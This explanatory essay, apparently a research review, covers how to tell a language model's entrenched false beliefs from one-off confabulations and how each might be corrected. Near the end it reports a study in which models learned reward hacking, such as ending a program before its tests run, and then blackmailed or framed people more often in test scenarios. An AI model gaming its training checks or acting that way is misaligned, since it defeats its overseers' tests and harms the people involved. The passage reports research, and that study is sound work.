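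Because their errors overlap, several models that agree provide less evidence than the same number of independent witnesses. If *k* models have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have led to almost no such cases.

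Models also give similar responses to questions with no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most answers compared it to a river. Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that part of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. A river is also not a false answer, so these results are evidence of shared habits rather than false beliefs.

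### Why did one study find so little overlap?

Tan and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. They concluded that such errors are often specific to one model.

Much of the gap between this figure and the 60% on HELM could come from which questions and errors the researchers counted. Kim, Garg and colleagues left out every question that either model got right. Tan and colleagues kept the questions that Llama answered correctly, and counted an error as shared only if Llama repeated it in every sample. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Qwen makes self-consistent errors on 1,000 questions and Llama gets 400 of them wrong. If Llama gives Qwen's answer on 60% of those 400, the two models share 240 errors. If Llama repeats the error in every sample for 40%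 of the 240, only 96 remain, or 9.6% of the original 1,000. Both findings could therefore be true of the same two models.

Question format also affects how often models share a wrong answer. A multiple-choice question on HELM has only three wrong options, while Tan and colleagues' models could write anything. Free answers should make two wrong models less likely to agree, but can make both more likely to be wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a large group of models the same 79 science questions in both formats. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model failed the same 10 questions, though not necessarily with the same answer.

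Package names are a useful comparison because models also write them freely. The five models in Churilov's study, all released between October 2025 and March 2026, invented 2,282 different names. On average, two models shared 22% of the names that either had invented, and about 5% of all the names were invented by all five. In a study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024, 81% of the invented names were each invented by only one model. The comparison is rough because the groups of models differ in size and quality, but substantial overlap evidently occurs outside multiple-choice tests.

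Errors shared by every model can still be rare. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used four models from different families, and all four were wrong on only 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of those six were not genuine shared errors. In one of the other four, every model gave the energy released by a reaction per mole, as chemists usually do, but the official answer was per gram.

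The models that Tan and colleagues tested date from 2024, and more accurate models tend to share more errors, so the overlap may be larger today. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the test on current models, letting them answer freely and sampling many answers from each.

### Should the exemption apply to models?

The main argument for keeping the cultural criterion is that it helps locate the source of an error. If only one model makes a false claim, the cause is more likely to be that model's own training or a chance guess. If models from several developers make it, they probably learned it from similar text or followed the same convention. The criterion also gives some idea of whether a second model could catch the error.

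But a shared error need not be a falsehood that people believe. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that in code written in the Rust programming language, 55% of invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items. The study suggests that the models' training data had the same gaps. If so, the models lacked the same information and made the same guesses, as may have happened with the seahorse emoji.

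Models can also persuade one another. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of small models exchanged views, and some reached confident agreement on false claims. This is closer to *folie à plusieurs*, in which people pass a delusion to one another, than to beliefs shared through a common upbringing. Testers should therefore question each model separately to find out whether other models already hold a claim.

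The argument against the criterion is that the exemption would excuse the errors that are hardest to notice. A user who believes that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis has no reason to question the same claim in a model's answer, and checking with a second model may produce the same error. An error that only one model makes is much easier to spot.

Shared errors can also do more damage. An attacker who registers a package under a name that five models invent can reach the users of all five. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, at least one of them with malicious software.

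The worry about diagnosing religious believers as ill does not apply to models, because calling a model's claim an entrenched false belief does not diagnose anyone with an illness.

Whether others share a false belief also doesn't tell us if it is entrenched or a one-off confabulation. The belief that cakes bake at 450°F, which Slocum and colleagues planted in a model, was fairly stable although almost nobody shares it. Two models might also guess the same package name once and never use it again. Churilov took only one answer per request from each model, so the results don't show how reliably a model repeats any of the names.

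Testers should therefore record who else makes a false claim, but still count it as an error by the model. For the knuckle claim, they would note separately that many people believe it, that doctors reject it, and how many other models repeat it.

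## Can the criteria be combined into one working test?

The first three criteria for a delusion, which are fixity, conviction and resistance to counterevidence, measure how entrenched a claim is, and well-founded true beliefs are entrenched too. A model that names Paris as the capital of France will do so in every conversation, with a probability close to 1, and will probably continue to when a user produces a forged atlas. That claim meets all three criteria as well as any false belief could. Even combined, the criteria can't distinguish false beliefs from true ones, so a tester has to establish that a claim is false using a source outside the model, such as a reference work or a calendar.

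Existing tools for finding errors have the same weakness. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested four common detection methods on 16 models and three question sets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of method and question set, the average score differed significantly between answers that stayed the same when the prompt varied and answers that changed. The score differed significantly between right and wrong answers in only six combinations, and in none of the four that used TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The methods were basic, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

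Greater stability can even be associated with more errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examined 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept. It reports that models which applied a concept more consistently were also more likely to repeat known clinical mistakes when the case was presented differently, after allowing for their scores on medical questions. Most of the variation was between models, so some other difference between them may explain the result. But one of Althoubi's experiments used a single model, Qwen3 8B. Its higher-probability answers were more likely to be right when it answered without reasoning, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning turned on.

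### Controls at both ends

The true claims used as controls must resemble the suspect claim. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, argued with models for four turns in favour of a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini switched from the right answer to the wrong one on 16% of general yes-or-no questions but on 57% of medical ones. A false medical claim might therefore seem easy to dislodge compared with a true claim about geography, even if it was no easier to dislodge than other medical claims.

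How a claim got into the model also matters. Slocum and colleagues planted true claims alongside false ones so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting which claims were planted. When they left the planted true claims out of the probe's training, it became better at flagging false claims about events before the knowledge cutoff, probably because it was then detecting planting as well as falsehood.

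Guesses make a useful second control. A tester could ask about people who do not exist, as researchers did with amnesic patients, and put the model's inventions through the same challenges. The suspect claim's score *x* then has a place on a scale between the average for guesses, *g*, and the average for known truths, *k*:

$$\text{position} = \frac{x-g}{k-g}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a model is shown a reliable source to the contrary, it keeps its guesses in 20% of trials, its true claims in 80% and the suspect claim in 65%. On a scale where guesses score 0 and true claims score 1, the suspect claim scores 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. It doesn't have to score above 1 to count as entrenched, because at 1 the model already keeps it as often as its true claims. If the model keeps guesses and true claims at about the same rate, the challenge can't separate them and the tester needs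 a different one.

### A test in six steps

1. Establish that the claim is false, and check the answer key, since some supposed errors in published experiments were correct.
2. Ask again in new conversations with different seeds, wordings and surrounding text, and count how often the same false claim returns. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, labels based on about ten rewordings agreed well with labels based on 30.
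3. Measure confidence in two ways, such as token probability and the model's own statement. Agreement between samples doesn't count here, because it has already served in step 2.
4. Give the model tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. Sutradhar and Roger also use questions that presuppose the truth. To keep its belief about cakes, for example, a model would have to object when someone asked why 350°F works so well.
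5. Present counterevidence of increasing strength, from "Are you sure?" to a reliable source, with a new conversation for each challenge.
6. Put the question to other models separately.

The true claims and the guesses go through steps 2 to 5 as well.

Confidence and resistance should be measured in separate conversations because measuring one can change the other. Huang and colleagues found that models generally gave way sooner when asked to state their confidence, although the researchers had expected this to make them firmer. After each turn, they also asked the bare question again and read the probability of "Yes" or "No" rather than relying on the model's reply to the argument, since a model might reject an argument in words while its answer shifted. They left this exchange out of the conversation that followed.

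Stated confidence is best compared within a single model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a narrow task, judging the age of a text's author. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, with a correlation of just 0.12, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly less confident when right. A score of 85 was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct.

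Cutoffs are partly arbitrary. Ganesh and colleagues call an answer stable if two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer at least 80% of the time. A model that gives one answer to nine prompts out of ten and another answer to the tenth scores 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, so the cutoff requires the same answer to about nine prompts in ten. Reporting the score itself avoids treating a false answer given to eight prompts in ten as a different kind of error from one given to nine. The Brown scale sets a precedent by giving clinicians six separate scores as well as a total.

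### Four false claims compared

The table applies steps 2 to 6 to four false claims. The ratings are rough judgements based on published experiments and reports. Parentheses mark ratings inferred from similar claims, and a dash marks a test that would be pointless because no single claim recurs.

| False claim | Repeats | Confident | Used in other tasks | Kept against evidence | Made by other models |
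|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's dates for Adam Kalai's birthday | Low | Low | – | – | – |
| Cakes bake at 450°F (planted) | High | Unknown | High | Mixed | (Low) |
| The year is still 2024 (Gemini 3) | Mixed | High | High | Mixed | Mixed |
| Knuckle-cracking causes arthritis (GPT-3) | (High) | Unknown | Unknown | (High) | (Mixed) |

The birthday example is eliminated at step 2. The planted claim survived long reasoning, but simulated search results weakened planted claims in general. Gemini 3's resistance to evidence depended on whether the evidence came from a user or from its own search tool.

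The ratings for the knuckle claim are the least certain. Most errors that Ganesh and colleagues found on TruthfulQA stayed the same when they reordered the examples in the prompt. Far more answers changed on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Llama 2 13B, for example, gave different answers to 61% of the Med-HALT questions, compared with 22% for TruthfulQA. This fits the idea that models learn misconceptions but guess the answers to obscure medical questions. However, for Med-HALT the researchers shuffled the answer options rather than the examples, which may be a harsher test. The resistance rating is based on Ma and colleagues' finding that corrective notes changed few wrong TruthfulQA answers.

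A total score would hide the most useful information in such a table. If a claim returns in every conversation but the model drops it on reading a reliable source, it is a default answer that the model barely defends. If the model states a claim with near certainty in only one setting, as when it gave a child the wrong publisher for a *Harry Potter* book, the prompt probably triggered a slip. If a claim seldom appears but the model defends it when it does, the claim may persist because of the conversation, since models change an answer less readily when it appears there as their own.

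Claims can also be stable but isolated, like those that Slocum and colleagues planted using paraphrases of a single description. Almost the opposite was true of the inverse-cube law of gravity, which the model used in calculations but rejected on inspection.

### How often do the properties occur together?

If the criteria nearly always agreed, two categories would be enough, and a tester could assign an error to one of them using whichever measurement was easiest. Nobody appears to have measured fixity, conviction and resistance on the same set of errors. Several studies have measured two of the three, with mixed results.

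Fixity did not guarantee conviction in Kim and colleagues' work. The share of errors that no rewording corrected fell from 36% to 4% once the models could answer "I don't know".

Whether conviction goes with resistance depends on how resistance is tested. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues found that models told to reflect kept confident errors more often than other errors, but that retrieved passages removed both kinds about equally well. *Feedback Friction* reports no significant correlation between confidence in a first answer and accuracy after feedback in two Llama 4 models. That experiment used five-digit multiplication, which doesn't test misconceptions, so the result may be weak evidence about factual claims.

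*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B had to choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and its final answer, when only one was right. On one set of reasoning problems, it chose the final answer 98% of the time. It never chose the earlier answer when that was the right one, and the average probability it gave its wrong choices rounded to 100%. The model seems to have chosen whichever answer it reached last, so its confidence did not indicate which answer had better support.

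The most detailed comparison concerns beliefs in general, true and false together. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, consider a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The claim about Oslo is more fragile, although its probability is the same. They define the stability of a claim *P* as

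$$\gamma(P) = \frac{|\{x \in X : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}|}{|X|}$$

Here *X* is the set of other statements that the model does not reject, and *t* is the lowest probability at which the model counts as believing a statement. If *X* has 500 statements and the probability of *P* stays above *t* given each of 400 of them, *P*'s stability is 0.8. Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities with probes in 12 models, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

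A claim's own probability accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in stability, depending on the subject. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, because the same claims tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability across different models. However, the probability and stability estimates came from similar probes, so shared measurement errors could explain part of this pattern.

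Dies and colleagues then paired claims of similar probability and had a simulated user dispute each one three times. The model's confidence changed more for the less stable claim in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, typically one to three percentage points per challenge, and in 24 combinations the margin of error included zero. The user also disagreed without giving good evidence. Stability in this sense helps only slightly to predict resistance.

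Links with other knowledge seem to matter more. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu and colleagues took true answers that a model gave in all 30 samples, so all were equally fixed. They then asked the model about eight or so facts related to each answer, such as other events in a person's career. When other AI agents pressed a wrong answer, Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points for the third of answers where it had done best on the related questions, and by 26 points for the third where it had done worst. Three other models showed similar gaps. The experiment included only true answers, but if false claims work the same way, use in other tasks (step 4) would predict resistance better than further repetition.

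Overall, the properties are too loosely related for one to substitute for another. Scoring each property separately therefore describes a model's error better than labeling it a "confabulation" or an "entrenched false belief", although those labels remain convenient for extreme cases.

### How many flagged errors are really entrenched?

Some uses still require a yes or no, for instance when a developer has to choose which errors to investigate by hand. The reliability of a flag then depends on how common entrenched errors are. If *b* is the share of errors that are entrenched, *s* the share of those that the test flags, and *f* the share of other errors that it flags by mistake, the proportion of flagged errors that are truly entrenched is

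$$\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}$$

Kim and colleagues' figures of 4% and 36% can serve as rough low and high values for *b*. A hypothetical test might flag 90% of entrenched errors and 10% of the rest.

| Out of 1,000 errors | 4% entrenched | 36% entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenched and flagged | 36 | 324 |
| Not entrenched but flagged | 96 | 64 |
| Share of flagged errors that are entrenched | 27% | 84% |

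Most of the test's flags are correct on common misconceptions, where entrenched errors are plentiful, but most are incorrect on obscure birthdays. A tester who tried it out on misconceptions could badly overestimate how reliable its flags would be on birthdays.

A second test with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Of the 132 errors flagged in the 4% case, the second test would also flag about 32 entrenched ones and 10 others, which raises the entrenched share from 27% to 77%. But the two tests together would miss about 8 of the 40 entrenched errors, where the first test alone missed 4. If both tests make the same mistakes, the share stays at 27%.

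This is a reason to combine tests that work in different ways, such as an indirect task and a challenge from a reliable source. Althoubi tried a learned combination of six signals, all taken from a model's own output, to pick out correct answers, but it brought no improvement on question sets other than the one used to fit it.

### Do the psychiatric words help?

A tester who has such a profile could just report that the model repeats a false claim, that its confidence in the claim is high, and that the claim is hard to correct. It is disputed whether the labels "delusion" and "confabulation" add anything to this description.

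One argument for using the psychiatric terms is that they suggest what to look for. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues cite psychiatric research in which delusions returned after remission more often than hallucinations did. They see a parallel in their own results, but they measured refusal and reflection, not whether a corrected error came back, so the parallel is a prediction that someone could test. The clinical literature also describes double bookkeeping and secondary confabulation, which models show and which the description "hard to correct" would miss.

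Others defend the words as the best available metaphors. Besides the point about sensory experience, *Confabulation* (2024) gives two reasons to prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination": it carries less stigma for people with mental illness, and it signals that nobody intended to deceive. Some critics would rather say that models "bullshit", meaning they produce text without regard to truth. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports Gunkel and Coghlan's reply that "bullshit" is human-centred language too and that the psychiatric metaphors are more apt.

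The strongest objection is that researchers do not use "delusion" and "confabulation" consistently. A table of terms in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) defines a delusion as "AI generated responses that are false", which covers every error. Suppose a model confidently gives the same wrong date however the question is worded. Xu and colleagues would call this a delusion and Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation, although the narrow sense of confabulation excludes it.

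The words may also encourage people to attribute a mind to the model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes Mills and Angell's proposal to use the term "AI mirage", which places the illusion in the user who sees reliability where there is none. It also cites an argument that human-centred terms such as "reasoning" have led even experts to overestimate AI systems. "Mirage" avoids this risk but does not distinguish persistent errors from ones that vary.

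Plainer pairs of terms do make that distinction. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) contrasts "stubborn" with "transient" hallucinations. Ganesh and colleagues use "prompt-agnostic errors" and "randomness", and say they chose such terms to avoid needless anthropomorphism. "Stubborn" can also mislead, because the word ordinarily suggests resistance to argument, while the definition requires only that samples converge on the same wrong fact.

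The psychiatric terms are thus more useful for designing tests than for reporting results. Clinical experience suggested checking whether a false belief resists correction and whether other beliefs depend on it, as well as measuring confidence. But a developer who reads that a model "has a delusion" still doesn't know whether the claim returns in new conversations or whether a reliable source would change it.

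## How does each kind of error arise, and what corrects it?

How a developer should correct a false claim depends on where the claim came from. When a model invents a birthday, it lacks the fact, so the developer has to either supply it or get the model to answer "I don't know." If the model is repeating a misconception, the correction has to displace an answer it has already learned.

### Why models guess

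Kalai and colleagues trace invented answers to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model has difficulty learning facts that follow no pattern. It can learn spelling from examples because the rules carry over to new words, but it can't work out Adam Kalai's birthday from other facts about him. A model that has never read the date can only guess, and because it has little reason to prefer one date to another, it may give a different one each time it is asked.

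A method that goes back to Alan Turing gives an estimate of how many facts a model has never read. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others are probably missing from it altogether. Using this idea, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining is, with a probability of at least 99%, no lower than

$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text.

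Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are each the only mention of that person's birthday. Then *s* is 0.2 and *E* is 364. The second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. If δ is zero, and users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, the model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

Birthdays mentioned only once in the training text matter because they indicate how many birthdays the model never read. The single mentions don't themselves cause the errors, since a model could memorise every date it read once. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its probabilities would match the training text badly, and pretraining tends to make that mismatch, δ, small.

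The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, so it accounts for confabulations but not for learned misconceptions. It also doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", since the answer follows from a simple rule. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model was poorly suited to the task, partly because it processes words as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly, so the remedy for this kind of error is better reasoning rather than more facts.

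### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess can't lower the score and might raise it. Even a model that picks a random date when asked for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

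They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *q*, the expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when *q* is greater than *t*. The table gives the expected score for three answers. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but their formula gives 3.)

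| Chance of being right | No penalty | 50% target (penalty 1) | 75% target (penalty 3) | 90% target (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that the developers of the leading models have not documented the rewards they use in training, so it is hard to check how far benchmark scoring has shaped those models. Experiments on other models support the argument. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated "I don't know" answers.

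### Teaching a model to abstain

The obvious remedy is to reward abstention during training, but a fixed reward can easily make a model refuse too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that search for information before answering. One model, trained from scratch with a reward of just 0.05 for refusing, refused 99.9% of questions. Adding refusals to the training examples instead had little effect, and refusal rates stayed at 10% to 13%.

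*KARL* attributes the collapse to the way this kind of training compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. Early on, many sets of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the training reinforces abstaining before the model has learned to answer. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that modest rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

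A fixed penalty also gives the model one attitude to risk, though a doctor and a quiz player would want different ones. *Honesty over Accuracy* trains a separate model for each penalty. An earlier attempt to train one model to follow any confidence target the user stated had failed, because the model behaved the same at every target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a detail of the training method.

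The method subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts at a question are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the method leaves them unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so they also become 1 and −1, and the larger penalty has no effect. He and colleagues removed the division and, to keep training stable, gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets.

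The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model then responded to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Over 1,000 questions, that would mean about 160 fewer wrong answers but also about 140 fewer right ones.

An error rate means little unless we also know how many questions the model left unanswered. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that errors fell to zero at a threshold of 100%, but a model can make no errors by answering nothing.

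Abstention is also a poor remedy for confident misconceptions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence was the best predictor of whether it would abstain, even when the instructions set no threshold. If a model treats a false claim as 95% likely to be true, it will answer at every target shown in the table (bottom row). Training can penalise that error if the question is among the examples, but this does little to help the model recognise its other confident mistakes.

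### Supplying the fact or checking the guess

Retrieval deals with ignorance more directly, by putting the missing fact in the context so the model can answer instead of abstaining. But it works only if the fact is in a document the software can find. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions can't be answered however well a model searches or reasons, so even a model with excellent search needs to be able to abstain.

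Comparing several samples can catch confabulations, because the guesses disagree, but it misses misconceptions that the model repeats. If the DeepSeek app had required two matching dates out of three before answering, it would have withheld all three of the birthdays it gave. The check takes several times as much computing for each question, and it also rejects correct answers that the model gives only some of the time.

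In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept that retrieval, consistency checks and training on human feedback are effective, but note that leading models still hallucinate. They argue that this is because these measures work against an incentive to guess as long as the main tests reward guessing.

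### How false beliefs get into the weights

Entrenched false beliefs have at least three sources, the simplest of which is false text. Large training collections contain many factual errors, and Kalai and colleagues list copying them as a separate cause of error. Further training partly corrects the copied errors when they are common misconceptions or conspiracy theories.

Even poor-quality text can give a model false beliefs. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate the documents they used to plant false claims, it rated most of them as highly likely to be machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Being able to recognise a dubious document evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning its contents. However, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models sometimes learn more during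 finetuning from sources that have proved informative.

A second source is training text that has since become outdated. A model trained in the spring of 2024 would name *Cowboy Carter* as Beyoncé's latest album, and would keep doing so after she released another, because nothing in its training would contradict the old answer. Gemini 3's belief that the year was still 2024 may have arisen partly this way.

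The third is generalisation from related facts, which requires no false text. A model can apply a real pattern to a case it doesn't fit, as may have happened with the seahorse emoji and with the confident errors that Xu and colleagues linked to similarly worded training questions.

### Corrections that last for one conversation

The easiest way to correct an error is to put evidence in the context, such as the passages that Xu and colleagues retrieved, but the correction lasts only until the conversation ends.

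A developer can apply the correction to every conversation by putting it in the standing instructions. This is practical for a single fact such as today's date, but not for thousands of misconceptions, many of which nobody has noticed.

### Editing a single fact

Mechanistic editing changes the model's weights, so the correction persists in new conversations. But the rest of the model's knowledge may not change to match it, as Slocum and colleagues found with their planted claims.

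Hase and colleagues measured this problem precisely by building an artificial world. They generated 204 million tokens of simple statements about people and things, such as where someone studied or what their occupation was, and trained a small language model on them from scratch. Some facts made others more likely. For example, graduates of one university might usually be politicians, while graduates of another might usually be film producers. They also fitted a statistical model to the same data to work out what a rational reasoner should believe after learning a new fact.

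For a person's occupation, the calculation is

$$P(\text{politician}) = \sum_u P(\text{politician} \mid u)\,P(u)$$

where *u* ranges over the universities the person might have attended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of one university's graduates are politicians, compared with 10% of everyone else. If an edit makes it 95% likely that someone studied there, the probability that they are a politician should be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.67.

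Hase and colleagues made each edit with a very small finetuning update, a technique that other researchers had found competitive with mechanistic editing. The edited model gave the new fact correctly every time. But when that fact should have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. For instance, after learning a new university for Grace Stone Coates, it still gave her most likely occupation as Hollywood producer instead of politician. The edits had almost no effect on facts about other people.

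The test model had only 83 million parameters and handled "and", "or" and "not" poorly even before the edits, so a larger one might do better. Even so, a developer who checked only the edited sentence would have recorded a perfect result and missed the problem.

### What should an edit change?

A formula determines what should follow from an edit in the artificial world, but Hase and colleagues argue that in the real world the right result is often unclear, even for a perfectly rational reasoner. Several of the twelve problems they describe affect the correction of false beliefs.

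One problem with editing a model's beliefs is that a new fact can fit many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from a third country. Another problem is that the right conclusion depends on the model's other beliefs, so two rational reasoners can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Edits also usually come without a source. A person who read that Seattle's Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so, but an editing method supplies only the sentence.

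It may also be unclear whose belief the edit changes. If a model represents many speakers, the correction might apply when it answers as an assistant but not when it writes as a character. And an edit could change a model's token probabilities but not its stated confidence, or the reverse.

Some of these difficulties are less serious when the edit replaces a falsehood with the truth, because testers can look up the related facts instead of working out what else would be true if a false claim were. But most published tests of editing turn true answers into false ones. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work that found planting falsehoods easier than correcting mistakes, so the published success rates probably overstate how well editing would correct a misconception.

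### Training on corrective documents

Synthetic document finetuning planted false claims more deeply than editing did, so it should be able to plant true ones too. To correct a false belief, the documents would state the truth and spell out its consequences.

Jose and Stastny (2026) found a limit to this in *Shallow Beliefs*. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets its reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the task, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in general, apparently because they associate cheating with bad conduct. The researchers tried to break that association by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws.

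The correction worked on the usual tests. The model spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate. The researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, and tested it in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Its average misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents, so the documents had apparently made the misconduct worse. Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misconduct.

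A further experiment suggests why. Another set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. The original model did not make this connection, but the model trained on these documents did give more consequentialist answers after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can add a new association fairly reliably, but that overriding an old one this way is difficult.

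This evidence is discouraging, because correcting an entrenched belief means overriding something the model learned earlier. But it comes from one model and one training environment, and whether cheating is acceptable depends on values as well as facts. The claim about baking cakes at 450°F also had to displace earlier knowledge, and it passed most tests of belief, but nobody seems to have checked whether it would affect what the model learned next.

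### Cleaning the data and retraining

Training a new model on corrected text can fix the widest range of errors, but it costs the most. It is best suited to errors that someone can trace to particular training examples, as Xu and colleagues did with one group of confident errors.

Deleting training text can't remove a false belief that came from generalisation, because no document states the falsehood. If nothing replaces the deleted text, the model may also have no answer and begin to guess, which would turn an entrenched belief into a confabulation. Replacing the text should avoid this, and it also worked better than deletion when Google DeepMind tackled Gemini's doubts about the date. Correcting outdated beliefs requires adding newer text, and the problem returns as the new model ages.

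### Side effects of the treatment

Training on documents can also damage knowledge unrelated to the claim. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with a method from Nutter and colleagues' *Grafting* (2026). They asked models whether each item on a list was real or fictional and read the probability of each answer. The list included real things, famous fictions such as Hogwarts, and newly invented names such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. *Separation* is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

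| Model (Qwen3-8B) | Separation, famous fictions | Separation, invented names | Probability that an invented name is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.8% |
| Finetuned on one false claim | 0.925 | 0.620 | 34.3% |
| Trained to believe claims in a tag | 0.985 | 0.842 | 11.6% |

The second row averages 25 models, each finetuned on 10,000 documents about a different claim. These models still recognised real things, but had become far more likely to accept things that don't exist. Treating one false belief this way could therefore make a model more likely to confabulate about other things, much as amnesic patients did when researchers asked them about Princess Lolita. The model trained on about a thousand claims with a tag showed less of this effect, perhaps because its training included ordinary questions and true claims.

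These documents confidently described false things, which may be why the model trained with the tag became more credulous. Documents that state the truth might be safer, but the experiment doesn't show this. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics may not reveal the problem, since the model scored about the same as the original on three of them.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that finetuning on a narrow subject also biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal what the training was about. More thorough training may reduce such problems. A commenter on *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes a fuller process that planted knowledge without reducing the model's capabilities, but took more effort and computing.

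### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a model invents a birthday for Adam Kalai, and a developer mistakes the error for an entrenched belief and finetunes the model on thousands of documents giving the right date. The model would probably learn Kalai's birthday but still guess everyone else's. The finetuning would also risk the side effects above. Repeating it for other people could make things worse, because in a study that Kalai and colleagues cite, finetuning on new information at first reduced false answers and later increased them.

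The opposite mistake is to treat an entrenched belief as a guess. The developer might penalise wrong answers, encourage abstention and withhold any answer that varies between samples. If 90 of a model's 100 errors are guesses and 10 are entrenched, and these measures remove 90% of the guesses but none of the entrenched errors, 19 errors remain and 10 of them are entrenched. The model is more accurate overall, so users have more reason to trust it, but repeated questions won't expose most of the remaining errors. The model also withholds some correct answers that it was unsure of.

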